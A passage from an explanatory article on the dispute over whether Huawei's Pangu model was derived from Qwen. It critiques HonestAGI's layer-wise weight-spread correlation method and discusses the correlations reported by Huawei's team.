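HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. This gave each model a series of numbers running from the first layer to the last. The series for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, which HonestAGI considered far above the normal range for unrelated models.

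Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It maintained that it had not developed Pangu by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. The Pangu team also applied HonestAGI's method to other pairs of models:

| Pair | Correlation reported by the Pangu team |
|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 |
| Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-4B | 0.87 |
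| Baichuan2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 |
| Baichuan2-13B and Pangu Pro MoE | 0.84 |

Baichuan is a separate Chinese company, and nobody in the dispute accused it of copying either model. Huawei had an interest in finding high correlations elsewhere, and it may have chosen pairs that produced them. But all these models have public weights, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

High correlations between unrelated models are unsurprising, because a standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number. If the spread tends to increase from the early layers to the later ones, any two models with this trend will correlate strongly. For example, two four-layer models with spreads of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99, even if no individual weight in one resembles any in the other. The trend is like the strong diagonal that Thakur and Khoury subtract, but HonestAGI's correlation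 does not remove the trend.

The disputed pair still had the highest of the four correlations, but a lead of 0.05 over three pairs chosen by the accused company is very weak evidence. To judge whether the lead is meaningful, an auditor would need many unrelated pairs with similar designs. A better test would remove the shared trend and compare individual weights. If Huawei started from Qwen, some of those weights should still match far more closely than chance allows, unless later training changed them almost completely.
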